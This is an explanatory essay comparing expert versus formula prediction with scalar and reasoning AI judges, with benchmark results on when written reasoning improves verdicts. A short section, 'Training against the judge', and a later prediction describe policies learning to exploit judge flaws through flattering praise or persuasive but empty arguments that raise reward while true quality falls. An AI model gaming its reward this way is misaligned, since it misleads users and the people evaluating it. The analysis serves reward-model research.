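Random weights were more accurate than the judges in four of the five rows and equally accurate in the fifth. They also beat the models of the judges in three rows. Equal weights beat the judges and their models in all five. The judges' figures are averages, but even individually, only five of the 29 psychologists and none of the students predicting grades did better than equal weights.

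The comparison for the Oregon admissions committee is the weakest. The committee had changed its rating scale, so its correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students and is very uncertain, a problem the other rows don't have.

The judges' choice of weights therefore contributed little. But someone still had to decide which cues to use and whether each one should raise or lower the score, and Dawes considers this the real skill of experts. In a study by Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated several features of each biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the pathologists' ratings of the separate features modestly predicted survival.

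### Why equal weights lose so little

In the lens model equation, the accuracy of any fixed set of weights equals R_e, the accuracy of the best possible weights, multiplied by the correlation between the scores the two sets produce. Equal weights are therefore almost as accurate as the best weights if both rank people in nearly the same order.

Take two standardised cues, such as a test score and a grade average, and suppose that the best formula gives the test score twice the weight of the grades and has an accuracy of 0.50. The loss from weighting them equally depends on how the two cues are related:

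| Correlation between the two cues | Correlation between the equal-weight and best sums | Accuracy of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| −0.8 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

If students with high test scores also tend to have high grades, both formulas put the same students near the top. Even if the weights are reversed, so that grades count double, the resulting sum correlates 0.80 with the best one when test scores and grades are unrelated, and 0.93 when they correlate at 0.5.

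Equal weights also have an advantage in small samples because nobody has to estimate them. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) explains that fitted weights partly reflect chance features of the sample, and that a few extreme cases can distort them. Both problems make the formula look better on the original cases than on new ones. The Illinois data had only 90 students for ten cues. The fitted weights had an accuracy of 0.69 on the students used to fit them but 0.57 on others, below the 0.60 for equal weights. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better on new cases.

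Wainer makes the stronger claim that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights, even when someone knows the best ones. Goldberg's patients are a counterexample. With 78 patients per cue, the fitted weights reached 0.46 on new cases and equal weights reached 0.34. Equal weights probably did worse because an accurate formula for these patients adds the MMPI score for schizophrenia and subtracts the one for psychasthenia, a term for anxiety and obsession. Patients who score high on one usually score high on the other, so reversing the psychasthenia score makes the two cues negatively correlated, as in the lower rows of the table. The cues therefore don't meet Wainer's own requirement that all cues be positively correlated after any reversals.

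### Random weights against hiring experts

Dawes reported only the average accuracy of the random weights. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, examined the full range of accuracy and also measured how much inconsistency reduces accuracy. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed each candidate through interviews, tests and group exercises, rated the candidate on seven qualities, including leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well these overall ratings and formulas that combined the seven ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

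They drew random positive weights in two ways. In the consistent version, all candidates in a run had the same weights. In the inconsistent version, each candidate had a new set. They did 10,000 runs of each.

| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
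| Random weights, same for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fitted weights, same candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Runs in which consistent random weights beat the experts | 77% | 100% | 100% |

The two random methods differ only in consistency, and using the same weights for everyone roughly doubled the accuracy. At company B the experts were hardly better than a formula that changed its weights at random for every candidate. At company A they were clearly better than that, so they must have had some idea of what mattered. (Random weights seem slightly better than equal weights at company B, but equal weights won about two-thirds of the individual runs there, so the difference means little.)

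The experts may also have seen test profiles and résumés that the formulas did not use, which should have helped them. But each expert had assessed too few candidates for Yu and Kuncel to measure individual accuracy, so they pooled all the experts. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from differences between the experts' standards, and a single expert might be more consistent than these figures show.

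### When adding up the cues fails

All these results depend on scoring each cue in the right direction. Suppose three unrelated cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome. Their sum correlates 0.52, but if someone reverses one cue by mistake, the correlation falls to 0.17, lower than that of a single cue. Wainer therefore advises discarding any cue whose direction is in doubt.

Interactions, in which the effect of one cue depends on another, harm additive formulas less than one might expect. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters built in interactions by multiplying an ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the result, because more of any feature always raised the value. Addition fails when one cue reverses the direction of another's effect. If bold managers succeed in volatile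 markets and fail in stable ones, while cautious managers do the opposite, boldness has no overall correlation with success in an even mix of markets. No weighted sum of boldness and volatility would predict success, but an expert who knew the rule could predict it well.

Badly scaled cues can also mislead a formula. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, based on five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, compared with 72% for linear models of their judgments, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had a few extreme values. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Dawes points out that an even simpler formula, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

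A formula also cannot use information that nobody has coded. In an intensive care comparison that Dawes and colleagues describe, a doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, and may have noticed useful signs that the system did not record. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors' judgments did. Dawes and colleagues recommend recording whatever experts believe they can see, even an overall impression, and testing whether it improves the formula. The formula still could not account for surprises like Professor Glotz's broken leg.

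### When conditions change

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, show that linear models can have an advantage over more flexible ones in a new hospital or a new decade. They assume that the relation between cues and outcome has a linear part, which stays the same across settings, and a nonlinear part made up of thresholds, curves and interactions, which may change. A linear model learns only the linear part, while a flexible model also learns nonlinear patterns from the old setting that may not hold in the new one.

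Let g_old and g_new be the nonlinear parts in the two places. The linear model has the smaller average squared error in the new place if

average of (g_old × g_new) / average of (g_old²) < 1/2

In the simplest case, the nonlinear pattern keeps its shape but becomes weaker. Suppose it has 40% of its old strength in the new hospital. The flexible model still applies it at full strength and is off by 60% of the old pattern, while the linear model ignores it and is off by 40%. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16 of the old pattern's squared size, so the linear model does better. If the pattern keeps 60% of its strength, the errors swap and the flexible model does better. In practice, the flexible model must also estimate the pattern from limited data. If this gives it a larger estimation error than the linear model, the pattern must keep more than half its strength for the flexible model to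 do better.

The proof assumes that the linear part stays the same, but it often changes. The Illinois parole table, for example, went out of date despite its simplicity. Leaving out a stable nonlinear pattern only makes predictions worse. Testing a model on randomly chosen records from the hospital where it was built cannot show which patterns will last, so Lin and colleagues recommend holding out all the data from another hospital, region or period for testing.

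## What carries over from clinicians to AI judges

The formulas in Meehl's comparisons succeeded in large part because they were more consistent than the experts. A scalar reward model is partly comparable to those formulas, and a reasoning judge to the clinicians. But on questions that take several steps to work out, the roles are reversed, so Meehl's results are not a reason to expect the scalar model to do better.

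### What the two comparisons share

Like a psychiatrist considering one prisoner's file, a reasoning judge deliberates over each case, writing about one pair of answers at a time. A scalar reward model instead applies a rule built from past records, as Burgess did. His points came from parolees' violation rates, and the model's weights come from raters' past choices.

Comparisons of AI judges also meet Meehl's condition of equal data better than most of the clinical studies did, because both kinds of judge read the same question and the same answers. Researchers can score both on thousands of examples. Recht's complaint about averages, made on behalf of patients, also matters less here, because one wrong grade among thousands does a developer very little harm.

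Language models can resemble experts in their inconsistency too. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared the two in assessments of neurodevelopmental disorders. Neither the experts' nor the models' ratings of a person's level of functioning were significantly related to their decisions about disability benefits, although one would expect them to be. A missing correlation is weak evidence of inconsistency, and this was only one task.

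### Two mechanical procedures

Both judges count as formulas by Meehl's definition, since even a reasoning judge is a reproducible computer program. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain that transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, compute deterministically, and that chance enters only when the software picks each token from the resulting probabilities. With a fixed random seed, the same input gives the same analysis and the same verdict.

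But a reproducible procedure can still be inconsistent. Yu and Kuncel's simulation changed the weights for every candidate. Fixing its random seed would make the scores identical on each run, but no more accurate. A fixed seed also makes an AI judge's verdict repeatable, but the analysis it writes is still a chance pick from many possible ones. A reasoning judge can therefore be mechanical and still have the inconsistency that made the clinicians less accurate.

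The two judges may also differ in how much they have learned from outcomes. Recht distinguishes mechanical rules in general from actuarial rules, which rest on the rates of past events. A rule that grants a tax credit below a certain income is mechanical but not actuarial. A scalar reward model is actuarial because its weights come from records of people's choices. A reasoning judge that works only from a prompt has not learned from those records, although developers can train one on them. If the test consists of more human choices, the scalar reward model has an advantage over the prompted judge that is unrelated to reasoning.

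A scalar reward model is also not very similar to Burgess's point system. It processes raw text with up to billions of parameters instead of adding up 21 factors. Experts chose the cues in Dawes's formulas and decided whether each one raised or lowered the score, while a scalar reward model learns both from raters' choices. It applies its rule consistently, but nobody can inspect the rule cue by cue, as a parole board could with Burgess's list.

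Finally, developers often build the scalar reward model and the reasoning judge from the same language model, so their mistakes may differ less than those of a psychiatrist and a table of points. If the language model never learned which oxide makes Mars red, both judges will probably get that question wrong.

### Working out what the first impression lacked

Clinicians and AI judges differ most in what deliberation can add. A psychiatrist who thinks longer about a prisoner reconsiders facts already in the file, which are his age, his offence and his work record. No calculation from those facts settles whether he will violate parole, because that also depends on future events. The psychiatrist still has to decide how much weight to give each fact, and a formula does that at least as well.

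Suppose a user owes £1,000. Each month the lender adds 10% interest and the user then pays back £200. The user asks how much will remain after three months. Answer A gives £669. Answer B gives £700, because it charges interest on the original £1,000 every month. Both are clear and well written. A reasoning judge can write out the balance after each step: £1,100, £900, £990, £790, £869, £669. The question contains none of these figures, so the judge has to calculate them, and the last one shows that Answer A is correct.

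The question already contained the information needed to calculate the loan balance, so in Recht's terms the judge has no more data after working it out than before. His proof identifies the best forecast for given data but leaves out the work of finding it. A forecast about a parolee can mostly be read from a large table of past cases, whereas a loan balance has to be calculated.

A network can do only a limited amount of this work without writing, because it passes each token through a fixed number of layers, each building on the results of the one before. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), this depth limits how many computations the network can do in sequence, while writing T intermediate steps raises the number to T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a very short chain of steps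 helps little, and that the gain on sequential problems comes when the chain grows in proportion to the input. These results describe what a transformer could compute in principle. A trained judge may do much worse, and a large one may calculate three months of interest without writing anything.

An experiment suggests that the limit matters in practice. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three language models from 2024 the same 800 arithmetic word problems twice. Once they had to answer within 32 tokens, and once they had up to 2,048 tokens to write out their steps. Accuracy rose from between 14% and 40% to between 74% and 94%, depending on the model. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, shows where the gain came from:

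| Calculation steps in the problem | Correct without written steps | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more (only 14 problems) | 7% | 93% |

The gap remained when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so the models were not just remembering answers. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, written steps raised accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, although the models may have seen some of those questions in training. On a programming test, explaining first cut the smallest model's accuracy from 74% to 46%, and Kurtulush does not explain why. The models in this experiment were answering questions, while a judge has an easier task in one respect, because it sees a proposed answer and may only need to check it.

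Grove and Meehl quote Meehl's everyday example of why people should trust formulas. A supermarket clerk adds up the prices rather than looking at the heap of shopping and guessing that it comes to about $17. Applied to the loan, the example favours the reasoning judge, which does the addition, over the scalar reward model, which has to estimate the total without working it out.

For many questions, a judge has no set calculation to follow. If a user asks for a letter of condolence, the judge can list the warmth, length and tone of two drafts, but it must still decide how much each quality counts. That puts it in much the same position as the psychiatrist, so Meehl's results are a better guide in these cases.

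### Training against the judge

A policy trained against an AI judge learns by trial and error, with thousands of attempts and a score after each one. Illinois prisoners did not get repeated attempts against Burgess's points, and they could not change their age or criminal record.

This makes a judge's rare mistakes much more important. Suppose a judge overrates any answer that praises the user's question, and only one test pair in a thousand contains such an answer. The flaw can lower the judge's test accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But once the policy is rewarded for such praise in training, most of its answers may soon begin with it. Meehl's comparisons were all decided by the average over a fixed set of cases, which barely changes with a flaw like this.

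The closest human parallel to a model trained against a judge is malingering, or faking an illness, because the patient is trying to mislead the assessor. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists malingering among the tasks on which formulas had a clear advantage over clinicians. This is weak evidence for simple scores, because a malingerer doesn't get feedback on thousands of attempts, as a model in training can.

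Kahneman and Klein also argue that a formula is suitable only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete. Training a policy changes the conditions by design, whichever kind of judge supplies the reward.

### When quick judgments deserve trust

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions by thinking of a single plan and imagining how it would unfold. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, and he stayed confident in his predictions even after results from the training school showed that they were almost worthless. Yet the two arrived at the same two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

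Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, because early signs exist and they had seen many sick infants. A stock picker has no such signs to learn, since the price already reflects any useful public information.

Kahneman and Klein use "intuition" to mean a judgment that comes to mind without explicit analysis, so their conditions apply most directly to a scalar reward model or a direct judge. Such a judge easily gets enough practice if developers train it on labels, because every labelled pair provides immediate feedback. For people, at least, practice is not enough. In an earlier study by Goldberg, which Grove and Meehl describe, human judges got immediate feedback on 861 cases and still did not come close to matching an equally weighted sum of four scores.

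Whether the environment is regular depends on the subject. A loan has one correct balance, but raters often disagree about which letter is kinder. Labels can also teach a judge the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, raters who miss confident errors teach a judge to reward confidence, and more labels from the same raters will strengthen the habit.

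So a judge trained on labels can be expert on some questions and not others. Kahneman and Klein find this pattern in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. A single accuracy figure for a mixed set of questions doesn't show these differences.

Explicit analysis gives people a chance to catch a bad intuition, but they often don't take it. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of students got it wrong, even at top universities. A reasoning judge may likewise write a page of analysis without doing the calculation that matters.

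A page like that could still make the judge more confident. Kahneman and Klein report that people's confidence often depends on how well their evidence fits together, even when the evidence is poor. A reasoning judge writes much of its own evidence, and each sentence tends to be consistent with the ones before it. Judges that write no reasoning may have a related weakness. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested a reward model for mathematics by pairing solutions with the wrong questions and by changing the numbers in the questions. It concluded that such models reward consistency.

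### Four predictions

If this account is right, written reasoning should raise accuracy most when the verdict depends on a chain of steps, as with the loan. It should do little for questions of taste, or for facts that can't be worked out step by step. Kahneman and Klein argue that consistency helps formulas most when the cues are weak, so on questions of taste a scalar reward model should match or beat a reasoning judge trained on the same preferences. If reasoning improved accuracy as much on letters of condolence as on loans, that would count against the whole explanation.

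A reasoning judge should also be noisier than a direct judge built from the same model, if both generate text with some randomness. Averaging the verdicts from several of its analyses should then recover some accuracy, as averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings did. If averaging changes little, most of the judge's mistakes come from a bias that all its analyses share.

Reasoning will probably raise an AI judge's confidence more than its accuracy, especially when the judge can't check its analysis against a calculation or a known fact. This prediction is wrong if judges become less confident when they find conflicting evidence in their analysis, and their stated probabilities match their success rates at least as well as they did without reasoning.

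The last prediction, where the studies of clinicians help least, is that accuracy on a fixed test set should be a poor guide to how well a judge resists exploitation when a policy is trained against it. A reasoning judge should be hard to fool with a false total, because it can redo the sum. But the policy should still find ways to raise its score on whatever the judge cannot check, such as by writing persuasive but empty arguments. A gold judge's scores would then level off or fall while the reward kept rising.

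## One model judging with and without written reasoning

Researchers can test the prediction that written reasoning helps most with chains of steps by having one model judge the same answers with and without reasoning.

### Small models on RewardBench

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports this test for three Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels. Its Chat category contains ordinary requests. Chat Hard contains trick pairs, in which the worse answer may be eloquent but wrong or address a slightly different question. In Safety, the judge should prefer refusals when requests are harmful and helpful replies when they are harmless. The last category covers mathematics and code. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

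| Parameters | Chat, off → on | Chat Hard, off → on | Safety, off → on | Mathematics and code, off → on | Average, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64% → 83% | 45% → 47% | 48% → 48% | 52% → 70% | 52% → 62% |
| 1.7 billion | 86% → 93% | 47% → 60% | 72% → 72% | 66% → 87% | 68% → 78% |
| 4 billion | 95% → 96% | 60% → 79% | 84% → 88% | 77% → 96% | 79% → 90% |

The average gain was about ten points at every model size. Scores rose about 20 points on mathematics and code, as the loan example suggests, but only a little on Safety. The two larger models also gained 14 and 19 points on Chat Hard, which mostly tests attention to the instruction. So written steps seem to help with checking in general, including checking whether an answer does what was asked. The prediction about chains of steps was too narrow.

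The smallest model did no better than chance on Chat Hard and Safety, even with reasoning. With reasoning, it also gave no readable verdict on 7% of the Chat Hard pairs. If those count as errors, the verdicts it did give were right about half the time.

Reasoning also spoiled some verdicts that were right without it. In mathematics and code, the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning corrected 16.6% of verdicts and spoiled 1.7%. In Chat, it corrected 2.7% and spoiled 1.8%, a net gain of only 0.9 percentage points. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the model's output is partly random in both modes.

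The researchers also tried to improve the 4-billion judge without switching on its reasoning:

| Addition to the judge | Gain in average accuracy | Computation, compared with the plain judge |
|---|---|---|
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 points | 8.2 times |
| A rubric | 4.9 points | 1.3 times |
| A reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6.2 points | 1.4 times, without the cost of writing the reference |
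| Written reasoning | 10.5 points | 1.8 times |

Rubrics did better than reasoning on Safety, with 95% against 88% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 84% against 72% for the 1.7-billion one. The safety rubrics described a correct refusal and included instructions to penalise both harmful details and needless refusals, and a judge that doesn't know this policy can't work it out by reasoning for longer.

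The figure of 1.8 times understates how much reasoning slows judging in practice, because it counts all the arithmetic, and most of that goes into reading the question and the answers. For writing alone, the 4-billion-parameter model did about seven times as much arithmetic with reasoning as without it on mathematics and code, and about four times as much on Chat. A model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time, so the waiting time depends mostly on how much it writes.

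### Position, length and other distractions

The same study took a sample of 1,000 pairs, changed something that should not matter, and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge still gave the same verdict.

| Change | Same verdict, reasoning off | Same verdict, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers swap places | 83% | 91% |
| The prompt claims that 90% of people prefer one answer | 87% | 92% |
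| The prompt attributes an answer to a known model or a human expert | 91% | 93% |
| The prompt assigns an answer's author to a group, such as women or refugees | 88% | 93% |
| The prompt mentions that an answer's author volunteers at an animal shelter | 89% | 94% |
| Another model pads the worse answer with redundant sentences | 74% | 83% |

Reasoning made the judge more consistent on average under every change. When the answers were swapped, the gain came largely from mathematics and code, where consistency rose from 76% to 96%. In Chat it was 95% in both modes. A judge that has worked out the right answer is probably less likely to rely on the order of the answers, so much of the gain in consistency may just reflect the gain in accuracy. On Chat Hard, however, naming an answer's supposed author in the prompt changed the judge's verdict slightly more often with reasoning than without it.

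### When reasoning spoils the verdict

Zhang and colleagues used RewardBench along with two harder collections, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Half of JudgeBench consists of college-level knowledge questions. The gains were again largest in mathematics and coding, while safety and knowledge gained little and sometimes lost accuracy. Overall results by model size were:

| Parameters | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Tokens written, compared with reasoning off |
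|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19 times |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 times |
| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 times |

They explain the differences between domains with three patterns, and give an example of each. In the first, the verdict depends on checking the answers. One problem required counting the factors of 7 in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of these numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, which makes 8. Without reasoning, the judge chose the answer with the more detailed explanation, even though that explanation had the wrong count for 49. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the correct answer.

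Written reasoning can also be redundant. On the Mars pair, the judge detected the copper oxide with and without it, so the longer analysis used more compute without helping.

In the third pattern, reasoning brings in irrelevant considerations. A medical question had several options, one of them about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a 128 Hz tuning fork. Without reasoning, the judge correctly preferred answer B, partly because B settled on a single option, as the user had asked. With reasoning, the judge treated the question as mainly about vibration, criticised B for not explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz, and chose A. The error could also come from a gap in the judge's medical knowledge, and its first verdict may have been right for a superficial reason.

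In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found a similar effect in people. Students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the other filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The second group's ratings correlated with the tasters' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for the group that gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler argued that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may have little to do with why they liked a jam, and then adjust their ratings to match.

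The tuning fork's frequency may have played the same part in the judge's analysis, as a detail that was easy to discuss but had little to do with which answer was better. The jam experiment also suggests that giving reasons makes ratings worse when the reasons replace first impressions that were fairly good, as the students' were. A small model's first impression of a calculation is often poor, so writing out the steps can do much less harm.

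*SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 small judges with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. The same judge could do better with the longer limit in one domain and worse in another, which supports the view that whether reasoning helps depends on the task.

### Paying for reasoning only where it helps

These results suggest using long analyses only for some pairs. Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest way to choose them, asking the model whether it needed to reason about each pair, but the Qwen3 models answered yes more than 99% of the time.

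They instead trained a router, a small separate network that reads a numerical summary of the question and both answers and chooses a mode. Its training data was 40,000 pairs that the judge had already assessed in both modes, with a record of which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took. Their method, RACER, looks for the choices that give the highest accuracy within a token budget. In simplified form, it maximises the average of

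correct − λ × cost

where "correct" is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is a price on tokens. The price rises during training if the router exceeds its budget and falls if it has budget to spare. Suppose λ is 0.02 and reasoning costs five units more than a quick verdict. The router should then use reasoning only where it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than ten percentage points. The loan pair would probably qualify and the Mars pair would not.

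A router trained on one mix of questions may choose badly on another. To guard against this, RACER gives more weight to the training pairs on which its current choices do badly. The weight is proportional to exp((average score − score) / τ), where the score is again 1 or 0 and a smaller τ makes the adjustment stronger. In the main tests τ is 1, so a pair with a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a pair with a right one. A similar formula can give more weight to expensive pairs, but the main tests did not use it.

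The clearest results come from two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, an ordinary model and a version trained to reason. They therefore compare separate models, rather than one model with reasoning turned on and off.

| How the judge decides when to reason | Accuracy | Cost, compared with never reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.3% | 1 |
| At random | 73.0% | 2.4 |
| RACER | 80.4% | 2.5 |
| Always | 79.9% | 4.1 |

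The router was as accurate as reasoning on every pair, with about 60% of the tokens. Randomly choosing which pairs to reason about used about the same number of tokens as the router but was seven points less accurate, so the router must have learned which pairs benefit. RACER's advantage over other routers was much smaller. With the Qwen3 judges, it was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three earlier methods, but used somewhat more tokens at two of the three sizes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing when to reason, and the choice of routing algorithm matters less.

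### Larger and newer judges

Larger models can do more without written reasoning, so they might gain less from it. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) found this in *Multi-Crit*, which tested judges that compare answers about images on one criterion at a time, such as logic or clarity. Judges with 8 billion parameters gained from written reasoning, while those with around 30 billion gained little. The gains were larger on problems with a checkable solution than on open-ended requests such as captions and stories. For each checkable problem, the answers were either both right or both wrong, so the judge could not choose between them just by solving the problem.

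But a frontier model still gained a lot from reasoning on hard questions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, each with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, both were direct judges that gave only a verdict and a probability.

| Test | GPT-5.6, off → on | Qwen3.5-4B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (factual and logical correctness) | 84.4% → 93.1% | 65.6% → 84.0% |
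| LLMBar (following instructions) | 87.8% → 89.6% | 67.3% → 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (choosing the best of four answers) | 82.7% → 87.8% | 72.3% → 85.0% |

On JudgeBench, reasoning removed slightly more than half of each model's errors. The small model gained twice as many points as GPT-5.6 because it started with twice as many errors. On LLMBar, which supplies many of RewardBench's trick pairs, reasoning again removed about half of the small model's errors but only about 15% of GPT-5.6's. So a stronger model seems able to detect when a response breaks an instruction without written reasoning, but still benefits from it on hard problems.

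With reasoning on, the small model was about as accurate on JudgeBench as GPT-5.6 was without reasoning, but it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop. The small model's results are less certain than GPT-5.6's because Subramanian tested its reasoning mode with the answers in only one order and cut the reasoning off at about 4,000 tokens, which forced a verdict in 26% to 63% of cases.

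Reasoning may matter much less when the judge already has the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models to judge whether an AI's answer to each of 600 difficult exam questions matched the verified one. Lowering the judges' reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points, from about 96.5%. Even on the 47 most ambiguous answers, where lower effort changed 13.5% of verdicts, accuracy stayed almost the same. However, low effort still allows some reasoning. The labels used to score the judges also came partly from their own majority verdicts, which would hide any mistakes they shared.

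Switching reasoning off may not remove it completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that write out reasoning before their answer even when told not to think. If a judge does this with reasoning switched off, a comparison of the two modes will underestimate how much reasoning helps.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model evaluate sources, and found that reasoning did not help them spot impossible statistics. Whether thinking was on or off, each model's responses to sources with impossible statistics and sources with valid ones differed by no more than 0.03 on the study's main index.

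## Scalar and generative reward models trained on the same preferences

Researchers have rarely trained scalar and generative reward models under identical conditions, but in the closest attempts, generative models did better on questions unlike those they were trained on.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama models of two sizes as scalar reward models and as direct judges, using preferences from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. They tested both kinds on new pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar sets, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

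| Reward model | New pairs from the training collection | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8 billion parameters | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Direct judge, 8 billion | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Scalar, 3 billion | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Direct judge, 3 billion | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The scalar models were up to three points better on familiar pairs, but the direct judges were about six points better on RewardBench. The direct judges wrote no analysis, so reasoning cannot explain their advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar models overfit, learning quirks of the collection along with people's real preferences. They think a direct judge learns more general rules because it has the harder task of processing an instruction and two answers in one text. A direct judge may also do better because it keeps the language model's own output layer, and with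 it more of what the model had already learned about good answers.

Extra training removed the trade-off. Wang and colleagues' improved judge, GRAM, was first trained to write pairs of answers to a question, without labels for which was better, and then trained on the preferences. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 70.4% on familiar pairs and 85.1% on RewardBench, higher than either ordinary model.

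*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared a scalar model, a direct judge and a reasoning judge, all built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reasoning judge wrote several analyses of each pair of responses and was trained to favor those that reached the right verdict over those that reached the wrong one. After training on 61,000 pairs from general requests, all three were right on about 73% to 74% of new pairs from the same source. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the direct judge scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower than both. However, the reasoning judge decided each verdict by majority vote over 32 analyses. Voting added 3.8 points, so a single analysis would have been about as accurate as the direct judge.

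Written reasoning made a much bigger difference when the training pairs came from mathematics, code and logic. The scalar model was right on about 94% of new pairs from that source, and the reasoning judge on 90.2%. But on RewardBench's mathematics and code questions, the scalar model fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The direct judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%, a gap far too large for voting to explain. The original Llama model, prompted to reason but not trained as a judge, scored 76.6%. Training on these preferences therefore left the scalar model and the direct judge worse than it at unfamiliar problems.

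The source of the analyses also mattered. Mahan and colleagues trained another judge to imitate analyses by a model that had seen the correct verdict. This judge matched the best reasoning judge on familiar pairs but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench.

Scalar and generative reward models sometimes cannot be trained from the same starting model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained a scalar model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but failed to train a generative one from it. It succeeded only with a related 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, so any difference between the two reward models partly reflects their different starting models.

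### Choosing is not scoring

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained scalar models and reasoning judges on the same 40,500 labelled pairs. The reasoning judges chose the better answer clearly more often on two collections of answer pairs, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. However, only the reasoning judges also learned from the annotators' written explanations, which may account for part of their advantage.

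Most of that advantage disappeared when the judges were used to train policies. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against each judge and measured how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests. With judges of 3 billion parameters, the win rate was 30.5% for the policy trained against the scalar model and 31.4% for the one trained against the reasoning judge. With judges of 8 billion, the rates were 33.2% and 35.8%, but the reasoning judge's policy did slightly worse on three of the four other benchmarks.

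The problem lay in how they turned verdicts into numbers. An answer's reward was the probability that the judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Once a judge has written its analysis, the verdict is usually settled, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judged one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. The probability also doesn't measure how much better one answer is, which the learning algorithm needs. A probability of 0.99 means that one answer is almost certainly better, but it may be only slightly better.

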